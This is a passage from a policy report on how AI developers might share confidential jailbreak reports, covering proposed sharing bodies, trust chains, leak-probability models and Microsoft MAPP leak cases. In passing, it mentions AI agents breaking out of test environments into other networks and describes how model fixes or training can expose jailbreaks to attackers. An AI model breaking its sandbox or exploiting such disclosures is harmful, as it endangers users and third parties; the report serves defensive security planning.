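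Gold Eagle would be a poor channel for A's jailbreak even with better protection. A jailbreak isn't a software vulnerability as the order uses the term. According to Steptoe, the process also ends with the flaw and its suggested remedy being published, which makes sense for software with a patch but not for a jailbreak that still works.

The AI-ISAC is closer to the Forum's subject, but the government doesn't appear to have launched it. The Trump administration proposed it in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The site added that this would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. Andersen also said officials were still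 looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

Since then the government's attention may have moved elsewhere. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which had been explaining the AI-ISAC to the public, had no visible part in it. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the task force met on 12 November and heard about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Such standards could cover some of the AI-ISAC's work without a new organisation, or set the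 rules under which one eventually operates.

### Two plans from industry

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chip maker NVIDIA, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the draft, as summarised in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), members would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would promptly notify affected organisations. Reviewers would look for lessons across the whole system around a model, including its suppliers. SAFE might then publish tests, detection rules and other guidance that anyone could use. The organisers invited outsiders to help write the rules. There is no sign that the exchange was operating by December.

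SAFE would have suited the break-ins of summer 2026 better than the Forum's agreement does. The Forum's categories didn't clearly cover the open internet connection in Irregular's test environment, but under SAFE's draft it would count as an incident with a supply-chain cause. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued in Muncaster's article that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an AI agent tested a boundary and failed to cross it.

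A group drawn from 120 organisations is less suitable for sharing working jailbreaks. Its size would make it harder to guess who had sent a report, but far more people could see the contents. SAFE plans to turn incidents into public guidance, so it would probably circulate mostly lessons, which would do less harm if they leaked.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI has a different purpose. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described plans for standards on testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and for certifying outside auditors. The companies hadn't decided what enforcement powers it would have.

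Reports differ on how far the plan has progressed. In mid-September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the companies both as "working on" a standards body and as "exploring" one. Later that month The Information, citing unnamed people, described the project as far along, but Stan's article noted that The Next Web had not verified this. None of these reports described a launch, so it is safest to treat the authority as a plan. The companies hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so even if it is on schedule, it may not exist yet in December.

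According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, the three companies first wanted a body they would run with the government. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang publicly objected to new AI rules, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. They hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself, which could duplicate the work of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They didn't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments.

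If the authority gains the power to punish companies, it would be a bad intermediary for voluntary warnings. A developer that sent it a jailbreak would be giving its regulator evidence of a defect. The Forum argues that companies share less when they fear regulators, and that would apply even though the companies had set up this regulator themselves. The authority could avoid this by receiving only the incident reports that its standards require and leaving early warnings to a separate organisation.

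### Whether another body is needed

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues against an AI-ISAC. It points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or malicious software. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats in dedicated groups, see them alongside other dangers, and know what their own sectors need. The government can already send them any intelligence it has about AI threats.

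IT-ISAC has an interest in this conclusion, as the Forum would, because it would lose some of its importance to a rival. Its argument is still convincing for attacks that criminals carry out *with* AI. A bank needs the same kind of warning about a fraudulent email whether a model or a person wrote it. The argument is weaker for flaws *in* AI models. A jailbreak is a defect in a product, and the people who can repair it work for a few developers, so a bank's security team can do little with a warning about one. IT-ISAC could set up a restricted group for those developers, but the Forum already has one.

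Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, made a similar objection to Gold Eagle. He told Cybersecurity Dive it was unclear why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could put more resources into existing structures. Alex Stamos, Corridor's chief security officer, wanted the government to rebuild CISA, because Congress had given CISA the task. Moussouris also doubted the Treasury's role, because researchers had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA. These critics objected more to the choice of organisation than to the idea of a central one, although Stamos also thought the private sector was already doing the job well.

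The case for an AI-ISAC is that developers and government agencies have no regular way to exchange warnings. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February that AI companies would probably share information about threats with each other and brief the government, which could then alert the businesses at risk. Andersen hoped to design it well enough that industry wouldn't feel it needed "a separate, parallel group". The Forum's members had signed their own agreement eleven months earlier, so an AI-ISAC would have to work with the Forum or persuade its members to switch.

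Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, wants a fusion centre where government and industry would combine what they know. Developers understand what their models can do, while intelligence agencies know more, much of it classified, about which hostile groups want those abilities and how they might use them. Hersman thinks the gap is most serious in biology, because no channels exist for discussing the misuse of AI there, whereas cyberattacks are common enough that organisations have built channels for discussing them. She also cites proposals from three think tanks for closer exchange, including one from IAPS for a single federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks.

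Hersman's main example is the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which also took Mythos offline. Anthropic disputed the government's decision and restored access on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. She blames the lack of standard processes and shared facts. With a fusion centre, officials and developers might have examined the jailbreak together before anyone decided on a shutdown.

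The same example also gives developers a reason to stay away, because a company that has watched the government withdraw a rival's product over a jailbreak may not want to share its own jailbreaks with a joint office. Hersman acknowledges that trust is low and sees this as a reason to build the connection. For that to work, the government would probably have to limit how its regulators could use information from the centre, at least while the developer was working on a fix.

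It might be better to start with a one-way arrangement, in which the government gives developers intelligence about attackers without asking for their jailbreaks in return. No existing industry group can generate that intelligence, and developers would take little risk by receiving it. The Forum or an ISAC could distribute it if enough of their staff had security clearance, so even this arrangement doesn't clearly require a new organisation.

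New bodies also make reporting more complicated. Lorenc expects that whoever finds a software flaw will need a flowchart of whom to tell and in what order. A developer whose model broke into another company's network during a test could soon have reason to notify the Forum, SAFE, the Standards Authority and an AI-ISAC. Each notification would need its own form and legal review, and would give another organisation a copy of the details.

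### Whether a hub can be neutral when its members pay

An intermediary has to treat members alike, even when one is its largest funder. It decides whose report to check first and whether to tell the others that a member has broken the rules. Both decisions are delicate for the Forum, because its members fund and govern it.

Suppose the Forum's staff found that one member had passed a rival's prompts to its own sales department. If all six members paid the same, losing that member would cost the Forum about 17 per cent of its fee income. A group of 20 would lose 5 per cent. A member's threat to leave is therefore strongest in small groups, though the Forum's three-year funding commitment reduces it. The other five members would also want the staff to act, since any of them could be the next victim, and the close watch rivals keep on each other is a reasonable protection against favouritism.

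They offer much less protection when all the members want the same thing. Members gain little when the hub warns a competitor outside the group, and they might all prefer to delay a publication that would embarrass the industry. This is a reason to doubt the Forum's neutrality towards outsiders more than its neutrality among members, though it isn't evidence that the Forum handles vulnerability reports unfairly.

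SAFE's draft has the same gap. It calls for independent governance in which no single vendor can control the findings, but several vendors with a common interest could still do so together. The Standards Authority's choice of staff may matter as much as its funding. According to 李's summary, the possible science advisers included Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although the organisers hadn't approached everyone on their list.

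Government support for an intermediary can change. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that American states and towns took on more of their own cyber defence after the federal government changed its support for MS-ISAC, the information-sharing body that serves them. The Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, is now testing OpenAI's technology with those governments. An intermediary that relies on a developer's tools may be reluctant to publicise flaws in that developer's models, though nothing suggests this has happened here.

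A mixture of funders would make the intermediary less dependent on any one of them, and board members from outside the industry could speak for the people a flaw endangers. Neither change would prove much by itself. A record of how soon the intermediary warned each affected developer, with members and non-members listed separately, would be better evidence. In its account of the jailbreaks that Anthropic published, for instance, the Forum mentions warnings to member firms but doesn't say whether anyone warned Mistral or DeepSeek.

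## Whether confidentiality survives a chain of trusted members

Suppose again that developer A's report goes through the intermediary to developer B, whose safety team gives it to a contractor, C. Each of them trusts the next, which suggests a reassuring argument:

1. A trusts B to keep the report secret.
2. B trusts C to keep it secret.
3. So the report is safe with C.

The argument assumes that trust is transitive, meaning that if Anna can trust Ben and Ben can trust Carl, then Anna can trust Carl. Sharing groups often act as if this were true. Linux-distros, for instance, lets someone it has vetted vouch for colleagues.

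### Why trust doesn't pass down the chain

Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argued that groups shouldn't assume A trusts C just because A trusts B and B trusts C. That assumption would let B add to the people A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge.

The first premise is the weak point, because A has probably judged only B's honesty. For the conclusion to follow, A would also have to know that B is a good judge of other people. *Trusting in Computer Systems* (Harbison, 1997) describes a financial officer whose boss has never doubted his honesty but doesn't trust his figures, because the officer drinks and his department's figures sometimes need correcting after a long lunch. Similarly, A may be right that B would never leak a report on purpose, but wrong to rely on B's opinion of a contractor.

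Even good judgement by B may not help A. In *Living in an Impossible World*, Christianson (2013) imagines that Alice asks Bob to recommend a garage. Bob recommends Carol, who has always given him excellent service because she would like to go out with him. Alice gets a worse deal, even though Bob was honest and right about how Carol treats him. Similarly, a contractor that earns half its income from B has a strong reason to protect B's secrets but much less reason to protect A's, especially if it doesn't know where the report came from.

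*The transitivity of trust*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains why people hesitate when a friend asks to share their secret with someone the friend trusts. Friends have a reason to treat each other well because they expect to keep dealing with each other, but that reason doesn't extend to each other's friends. The friend's recommendation is also sincere but too optimistic, because it is based mostly on how the third person treats the friend.

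Suppose B has a 1 per cent chance of mishandling A's secret. If C is equally reliable towards A, the chain fails about 2 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99 × 0.99). If C has a 10 per cent chance of mishandling a stranger's secret, the chain fails about 11 per cent of the time. A can't tell from B's experience with C which figure is closer to the truth.

C may also break A's terms while following B's instructions exactly. In another of Christianson's examples, Carol gives Alice a misleading message to pass to Bob, because Bob's security rules require it and Alice doesn't know those rules. Bob never breaks a promise to Alice. Among AI developers, B's standard contract might require C to notify any company whose product is vulnerable, so C could send A's prompts to outsiders while complying with the contract.

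Unlike trust, reliance passes down the chain. Harbison points out that if A relies on B for something, and B relies on C for it, then A relies on C, whether or not A agrees or knows. This is harmless if A can check the result. In Christianson's example, Alice can rely on a security certificate without trusting the people behind it, because the tests are public and she can repeat them. But A cannot test whether C has told anyone, so A bears the risk of C's conduct without having assessed it. B may also prefer not to mention C, because hiring help suggests that B's model has the flaw.

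In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, the philosopher Mark Alfano agrees that people often trust someone who trusts a person they distrust, but he thinks trust is then not working as it should. If you discover that a friend tells a sibling everything, you will avoid telling the friend anything you wouldn't tell the sibling. A sharing group could try to meet Alfano's standard by having members approve one another's contractors in advance. Originator control comes close to this, because A decides about C directly. Without such a rule, A's only remedy is to stop confiding in B, which it won't do until it finds out about C.

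### How long a secret lasts among many readers

Even if A vetted every reader itself, the number of readers would still matter. The simplest model assumes that each reader has the same small chance of leaking the report in any year, that readers leak independently of one another, and that one leak ends the secret. The probability that the report is still secret is then

P = exp(−*n* × *r* × *t*)

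where *n* is the number of readers, *r* is the leak rate per reader per year, *t* is the time in years, and "exp" means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Under this formula, 120 readers over one year carry the same risk as 60 readers over two.

Suppose six firms each have 20 people who read the report, and *r* is 1 per cent. The probability that the report is still secret is about 0.91 after 30 days and about 0.30 after a year. Half of such reports would leak within about seven months. If only five people at each firm read it, the probability after a year would rise to 0.74.

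The table holds the number of readers at 120 and varies the leak rate. The two lowest rates come from research on exposed conspiracies, described in the next part. The other two are invented.

| Leak rate per reader per year | Still secret after 30 days | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.025% | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
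| 1% | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

A month-long embargo is therefore much easier to keep than a promise that lasts as long as a model is in service. This is a problem for model vulnerabilities, which may need to stay secret for years.

In the earlier example, exchanging reports stopped being worthwhile for the two developers once each report had an 8 per cent chance of leaking. For a report with 120 readers to stay below that chance over a year, each reader's annual chance of leaking it would have to be under about 0.07 per cent, or one leak in roughly 1,400 reader-years (one reader-year is one person knowing the secret for one year).

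Nobody appears to have measured the leak rate for a group of AI developers, and even a perfect record so far would be weak evidence that the rate is low. If 120 people had been reading the Forum's reports since March 2025 and none had leaked anything by December 2026, that would be 210 reader-years without a leak. A group with a true rate of 1.4 per cent per reader per year would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of such a record. The evidence would be weaker still if some leaks went unnoticed.

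### A leak rate from exposed conspiracies

The best-known attempt to estimate a leak rate comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by calculating how soon someone would have talked. He started from three secrets that people inside the institutions had exposed:

- PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Grimes assumed that 30,000 people had kept it secret for six years.
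- The Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from African-American men with syphilis. He assumed 6,700 people and 25 years.
- The FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. He assumed 500 people and six years.

For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time the secret came out, and used that to calculate the chance that any one person would expose it in a given year. This was about 4 in a million for the first two and 245 in a million for the FBI. At the lowest rate, 120 readers would have a better than 99.9 per cent chance of keeping a report secret for a year. If the rate were 1 per cent, about 2,400 times the lowest, they would probably fail.

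Grimes made his estimates low so that conspiracies would look as durable as possible. His figure for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, though he acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew of the programme. Robbins (2017) suggested in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 0.04 per cent, and if it was 30, about 0.4 per cent. Changing only this guess about how many people knew of PRISM lowers the chance that 120 readers keep a secret for a year from near certainty to 0.95 or 0.61.

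Another bias works in the opposite direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only conspiracies that were exposed. Nobody can count those that stayed secret, and leaving them out makes people seem more likely to talk than they are. Grimes admitted this was possible but thought his other assumptions more than offset it. Without better data, we can't tell which bias is larger.

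The cases also differ from one another and from an exchange between AI developers. Researchers on the Tuskegee experiment published their results in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret outside the group of men they deceived. Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the three people who exposed the secrets, Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst, were not conspirators but had discovered what others were doing. Hagen thinks Grimes could reply that all three were at least insiders. But then the number that matters is how many people could have found out, which is neither the number of conspirators nor the size of the staff. An AI company would make the same mistake if it counted only its safety team as readers when 200 other employees could open the team's shared folder.

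Grimes's rate also counts only leaks that made a secret public. Hagen notes that someone may tell a friend or relative who tells nobody else. Even one such disclosure of a jailbreak can do harm if the listener is a criminal, so the rate that matters to a developer is probably higher than Grimes's estimate. On the other hand, an engineer with a set of prompts has no scandal to expose, which was the motive of the three whistleblowers. The engineer may have less to fear, though, because two of the three cases come from law enforcement and security services, where, as Robbins observes, breaking secrecy has extreme consequences.

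Robbins found that Grimes's original equation mishandled groups whose size changes, and *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced it with one that adds up the risk over time. The conclusions about groups of constant size didn't change. The correction matters for AI developers because employees who leave a company still know its secrets. If 20 per cent of the 120 readers leave each year and their successors also read the report, 192 people know the secret after three years, and the total exposure is 468 reader-years instead of 360. At a leak rate of 0.1 per cent per reader per year, the chance that the secret survives those three years falls from 0.70 to 0.63.

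The corrected equation still has a second problem, which is easier to see in the step-by-step derivation in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022). Grimes calculates the probability that somebody leaks in a given year, then uses it as the expected number of leaks, which can be greater than 1. Because a probability can't exceed 1, his formula gives at most a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year, however many conspirators there are. This makes little difference when leaks are rare. But for 120 readers who each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, his formula gives a 0.50 chance of secrecy after a year, while the simpler formula gives 0.30.

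The larger figure of 1 per cent is still only an illustration, with no data behind it. But the formula is useful for comparing choices, because whatever the true rate is, halving the number of readers has the same effect as halving the time the secret must be kept. Grimes suspected that conspiracies last mainly because few people know about them, and Ross points out that arguments of this kind can't rule out small conspiracies that never need new members.

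### When recipients tell other people

The calculation so far assumes that the number of readers is fixed at the start, but readers can pass the information on. B's engineer might tell a contractor, who then tells a colleague. Some of this sharing may be authorised, but it still adds to the number of people who could leak.

Suppose each person who learns the secret tells *m* others on average. One first recipient leads to *m* people at the next step, *m*² at the step after that, and *m*³ after that. The expected total, including the first recipient, is

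1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

as long as *m* is below 1. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and they use the same model for family trees and epidemics. Combining it with the leak model gives a rough idea of the consequences for the 120 original readers, if everyone has a leak rate of 1 per cent and onward disclosure happens early in the year.

| People each holder tells (*m*) | Expected total per first recipient | Expected total from 120 | Still secret after a year |
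|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 120 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 133 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 240 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,200 | under 0.001 |

When *m* is 1 or more, the expected total has no finite limit. A chain may still die out if its first few members happen to tell nobody. In reality, the total also stops growing once everyone interested in the secret has heard it, but for a jailbreak that could be thousands of people.

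The average can be high even if almost everyone is discreet. If 99 holders out of 100 tell nobody and the last one forwards the report to a mailing list of 100 people, *m* is 1. A group therefore gains more by preventing a few mass disclosures than by discouraging many private conversations. A given reduction in *m* matters most when *m* is close to 1. Reducing it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total from 10 to 5, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the total only from 1.25 to 1.11.

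The rate of onward disclosure among AI developers is unknown, like the leak rate. The group could learn something about it by asking each recipient to record whom it tells. Those records would miss most unauthorised disclosures, so they would give only a minimum for *m*.

### One failure that reaches everyone

Both models assume that people leak independently of one another. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, states this assumption explicitly and adds that the risk doesn't depend on what has happened before. In a sharing group, however, one event can expose every member's reports at once. An attacker could break into the intermediary. Several members could use the same contractor, as four developers did with Irregular. A court could also order the intermediary to hand over its files, and the information would then leave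 the group even if everyone involved behaved honestly.

Shared failures are easy to add to the formula. If *c* is the yearly rate of an event that exposes everything, then

P = exp(−(*n* × *r* + *c*) × *t*)

Suppose *c* is 2 per cent and the individual leak rate is Grimes's 4 in a million. The chance that the secret survives a year is 0.98, and nearly all the risk comes from the shared event, so cutting the readers from 120 to 30 makes almost no difference. If the individual rate is 1 per cent, the shared event hardly matters, because individual readers will probably leak first. A group of careful people therefore gains more from securing its hub than from removing readers, while a careless group gains more from removing readers.

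Sharing a contractor can even make a single report safer. Suppose each of the six firms gives the report to a contractor that has a 1 per cent chance of a breach in a year. The chance that at least one contractor suffers a breach is about 5.9 per cent if the firms use six that fail independently, and 1 per cent if they all use the same one. The danger of a shared contractor is that one breach exposes more. If each firm also gives its contractor ten secrets of its own, the average loss is 0.6 secrets a year either way, but a breach at the shared contractor exposes all 60, while a breach at one of six separate contractors exposes ten.

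A good record is also less informative about shared failures than about individual ones. By December 2026, the 120 readers in the earlier example would have provided 210 reader-years of evidence, while one intermediary would have provided less than two years of evidence about itself. An intermediary that suffers a major breach once a decade would probably have had a clean record so far.

### The most willing member decides

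Some leaks come from people who believe they are doing the right thing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered groups whose members all want what is best for the group and can each take an action that affects everyone. They showed that if each member acts on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is good for the group.

Publishing a jailbreak fits this description. Suppose publication would do more harm than good, and each company has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly deciding to publish. With six companies, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. If all 120 readers felt entitled to decide for themselves, publication would be almost certain. Vetting members for honesty would not prevent this, because the mistakes in this example are honest ones.

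*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a related problem in auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. In a sharing group, the company that publishes is likewise the one with the most favourable estimate of the consequences, and the others' silence should make it doubt that estimate.

The same problem probably affects onward disclosure. Each holder decides whether an outsider is trustworthy enough to receive the report, and the outsider gets it if even one holder says yes. The report therefore tends to spread as far as the most trusting holder would send it, which gives A another reason to doubt that a long chain is safe.

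To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. Schubert's (2022) Effective Altruism Forum entry on the curse gives leaks about weapons technology as an example and describes three ways to avoid them: the group can adopt a procedure for deciding together, members can consult one another before acting, or they can agree to defer to the others. A group of AI developers could require any member that wants to publish a flaw early to make its case to the others first.

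Critics think such a rule would suppress valuable disclosures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support the principle. In two of Grimes's cases, Buxtun and Whitehurst raised their concerns with superiors, who didn't act on them, before the public learned what was happening. If Buxtun had deferred to the people around him, patients would have gone without treatment for longer, and if Whitehurst had, courts would have kept relying on unsound evidence.

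The principle is more convincing for working jailbreak prompts than for those scandals, because a group that withholds a prompt can still publish it later but can't take it back after that. It is less convincing when all the members benefit from silence. A reasonable compromise would forbid members to release working prompts on their own, but let any member or employee tell an independent body that a dangerous flaw remains unfixed. This would give a worried engineer an alternative to the press without giving attackers the prompts.

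### Leaks without a leaker

A secret can also leak even if every recipient follows the rules. The two routes described here are inferences from how developers repair their models, and it is unclear how often attackers use either one.

The first route is a visible fix. Attackers have long compared software before and after an update to find out what the update repaired. They can do something similar with an AI model by sending it the same prompts every week and noting which answers change. Suppose an attacker sends 5,000 prompts, and one week the model refuses 30 that it used to answer. If all 30 disguise a harmful request as a translation exercise, the attacker has learned roughly what the flaw was and can look for prompts that still work on models whose developers haven't fixed it yet.

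In that case, the first developer to deploy a fix puts slower developers at risk. A group could reduce this risk by having all its members deploy their fixes on the same day, but the faster developers' users would be unprotected until then. It also wouldn't help developers outside the group, who might not know they needed a fix by that day. A developer could instead leave the model's answers unchanged for a while and watch for accounts that use the technique. This reveals less, but it lets some attacks succeed, which would be hard to justify for the most dangerous jailbreaks.

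The timing of fixes may give away the source too, since the originator's model is likely to change first.

The second route is training, because B may train its model on A's prompts, or variations of them, to close a safety gap. The Forum's agreement appears to permit this. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, especially those repeated many times, so a patient outsider might get B's model to output something close to the prompts A sent in confidence.

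The risk depends on what B trains the model to do. If B trains it to refuse A's prompts, it learns to produce refusals and is less likely to learn the wording of the prompts. If B trains it to invent new attacks for internal testing, it learns to write jailbreaks, and anyone who gains access to it could use it to generate more. If B trains it as a filter, it can't write anything, but an attacker can still find out what triggers it by varying a prompt until it is no longer blocked.

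Training a model on the information also makes it hard to keep a promise to delete it. B can delete A's report when an agreed period ends or when B leaves the group, but it can't easily remove what its model learned from the report. If B has released the model's weights, outsiders can search their own copies for the prompts for as long as they like.

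## Leaks from vetted groups

Security companies and software makers have shared secrets in vetted groups for decades, so there are some real cases to compare with the invented leak rates. A leak is proven when whoever controlled the secret confirms that a recipient passed it on or that an outsider got in. A leak is only suspected when attackers seem to know about a flaw too early, because they may have found it themselves. Microsoft's early-warning programme has been suspected of leaking three times, and only the 2012 leak is proven.

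### How Microsoft warns security companies

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives makers of security products, such as antivirus software, details of flaws in Microsoft's software shortly before Microsoft releases the fixes. Microsoft created it in 2008 because attackers had become quick at working out what each monthly update fixed and attacking customers who hadn't installed it. Security companies also had to work out the flaws from the update before they could block the attacks. Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the program, wrote that these companies used to release their protection hours or days after an update, and that with advance notice they usually had it ready the same day.

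In 2012 Microsoft gave members a technical description of each flaw, step-by-step instructions for recognising a file or network message that would trigger it, and a proof of concept (a file or program that demonstrates the flaw). The proofs of concept were harmless in themselves, but they contained the exact condition that triggered the flaw. Members could use them to check that their products caught the attack, but an attacker could also use them as a starting point for an attack.

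Members of Microsoft's program signed a non-disclosure agreement and promised not to release their own protection before Microsoft released its update. Microsoft gave them only as much notice as they needed to prepare, in case someone leaked. The group was still large, with nearly 80 companies in 2012, according to Infopackets' *Microsoft Suffers Major Security Leak*, and 80 in 2021, about ten of them in China, according to Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal.

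### The member that Microsoft expelled

The proven leak involved a flaw in Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets people control a Windows computer over a network. According to *INFOCON Yellow* (Frantzen, 2012), security researcher Luigi Auriemma found the flaw on 16 May 2011, and Microsoft learned of it on 24 August through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to software makers. Microsoft released the fix on 13 March 2012.

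On 15 March Microsoft learned that someone had published code that used the flaw to crash computers. It announced in *Proof-of-Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) that the code's details appeared to match what it had given MAPP members, and that it was investigating.

Auriemma had already recognised the code. It included the sample packet of data that he had sent to the Zero Day Initiative, so it came from someone who had received that packet. According to SC Media, the code also contained the text "MSRC11678", which refers to the Microsoft Security Response Center. He concluded that Microsoft had written the program for its own tests and that it had probably leaked on its way to partners.

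In May, Microsoft named Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, as the source. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that the company had breached its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the programme. The announcement didn't specify which data had leaked, but SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* identified it as the Remote Desktop code. Microsoft also strengthened its controls, starting with that month's updates, but didn't describe the changes.

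Microsoft never explained how it had traced the leak to DPTech or said whether DPTech had acted deliberately. If every member received the same file, the reference number would have shown that the file came from Microsoft but not which member's copy had leaked.

The public evidence suggests the embargo held, because the code surfaced two days after the fix, but the content didn't stay secret. Many customers hadn't yet installed the update, and some test updates for days or weeks first, so a working demonstration was still dangerous. Auriemma had been holding back his original analysis and code, but he published them on 16 March, reasoning that the secret was out. Frantzen's organisation, the SANS Internet Storm Center, raised its public alert level for 24 hours because it expected attackers to move faster.

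### The Exchange attacks of 2021

Nine years later, hackers used four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which runs email for companies and governments, to break into organisations around the world. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that they left hidden ways back into at least 30,000 organisations in the United States. The table combines KrebsOnSecurity's timeline with the date Microsoft sent members its proof of concept, which is reported in Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak*.

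| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Earliest attack that the security firm Volexity later found in its records |
| 5 January | DEVCORE, another security firm, reports two of the flaws to Microsoft |
| 2 February | Volexity warns Microsoft that attackers are using the flaws |
| 18 February | Microsoft tells DEVCORE that it plans to release the fix on 9 March |
| 23 February | Microsoft sends proof-of-concept code to MAPP members |
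| 26–27 February | Targeted attacks turn into mass scanning for vulnerable servers |
| 2 March | Microsoft releases the fix, a week early |

The attacks were already under way seven weeks before Microsoft sent the February notice, so a leak of the notice can't have started them, but it could have caused them to spread. The mass scanning started three days after the notice, and according to Help Net Security, some tools from this second wave resembled Microsoft's proof of concept. Investigators therefore looked at whether a member had leaked it, by accident or on purpose.

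The resemblance is weaker evidence of a leak by a member than it seems, because DEVCORE had given Microsoft a working attack in January. If Microsoft based its proof of concept on that attack, the hackers' tools would resemble both, and the leak could have come from DEVCORE, Microsoft or a member. Breaking Defense's *How Did Multiple Threat Groups Know About Exchange Patches Before Release* (2021) reported that DEVCORE denied sharing the information or being hacked. Microsoft saw no sign of a leak from inside the company. There may also have been no leak from the defenders, since the hackers who had been using the flaws since January could have shared or sold their tools.

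Only some of the 80 members received the code, and Microsoft declined to say whether they included Chinese companies. *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Claims Journal, reports that Microsoft had suspected at least two Chinese members. It names neither company and cites no finding against them, so this leak is still only suspected.

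One early disclosure in this case did no visible harm. On 5 January, DEVCORE's researcher announced on Twitter that he had just reported a flaw that was probably his most serious yet. He didn't name the product, and after the fix came out he joked that nobody had guessed it.

### SharePoint in 2025 and the new limits

The next suspected leak involved SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. A researcher demonstrated a flaw in it at a hacking contest in May 2025. Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Rambler's *Microsoft ограничила доступ китайских компаний к системе кибербезопасности*, a Russian news item that gives no source for the dates. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025), citing Microsoft, dates the first attacks to 7 July, a day before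 the scheduled update. The hackers eventually broke into more than 400 companies and government agencies, including the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons.

On 25 July, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating whether MAPP had leaked. The timing suggests a leak, but members had known about the flaw for two of the seven or eight weeks between the contest and the update, so an attack that began on a random day in that period would have had about a one-in-four chance of coming after the first notice. It would have been less likely to begin on the same day as the third notice. However, Microsoft releases updates on a known schedule, so anyone who expected a fix on 8 July had a reason to use the flaw on 7 July.

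Later attacks are even easier to explain. The first fix was incomplete, and attackers could study it, as they study every update, to look for what it had missed.

Microsoft did not publish its conclusions. A spokesman, David Cuddy, told Bloomberg there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that several outside experts suspected a leak.

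Microsoft changed the programme anyway. In July 2025 it stopped sending proofs of concept to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Cuddy said these members would get a more general written description, at the same time as the fix. They had previously received at least 24 hours' notice. Microsoft now divides MAPP into four levels:

| Level | Notice before the monthly update | Who qualifies |
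|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | New members, and any member that must report flaws to others by law or policy |
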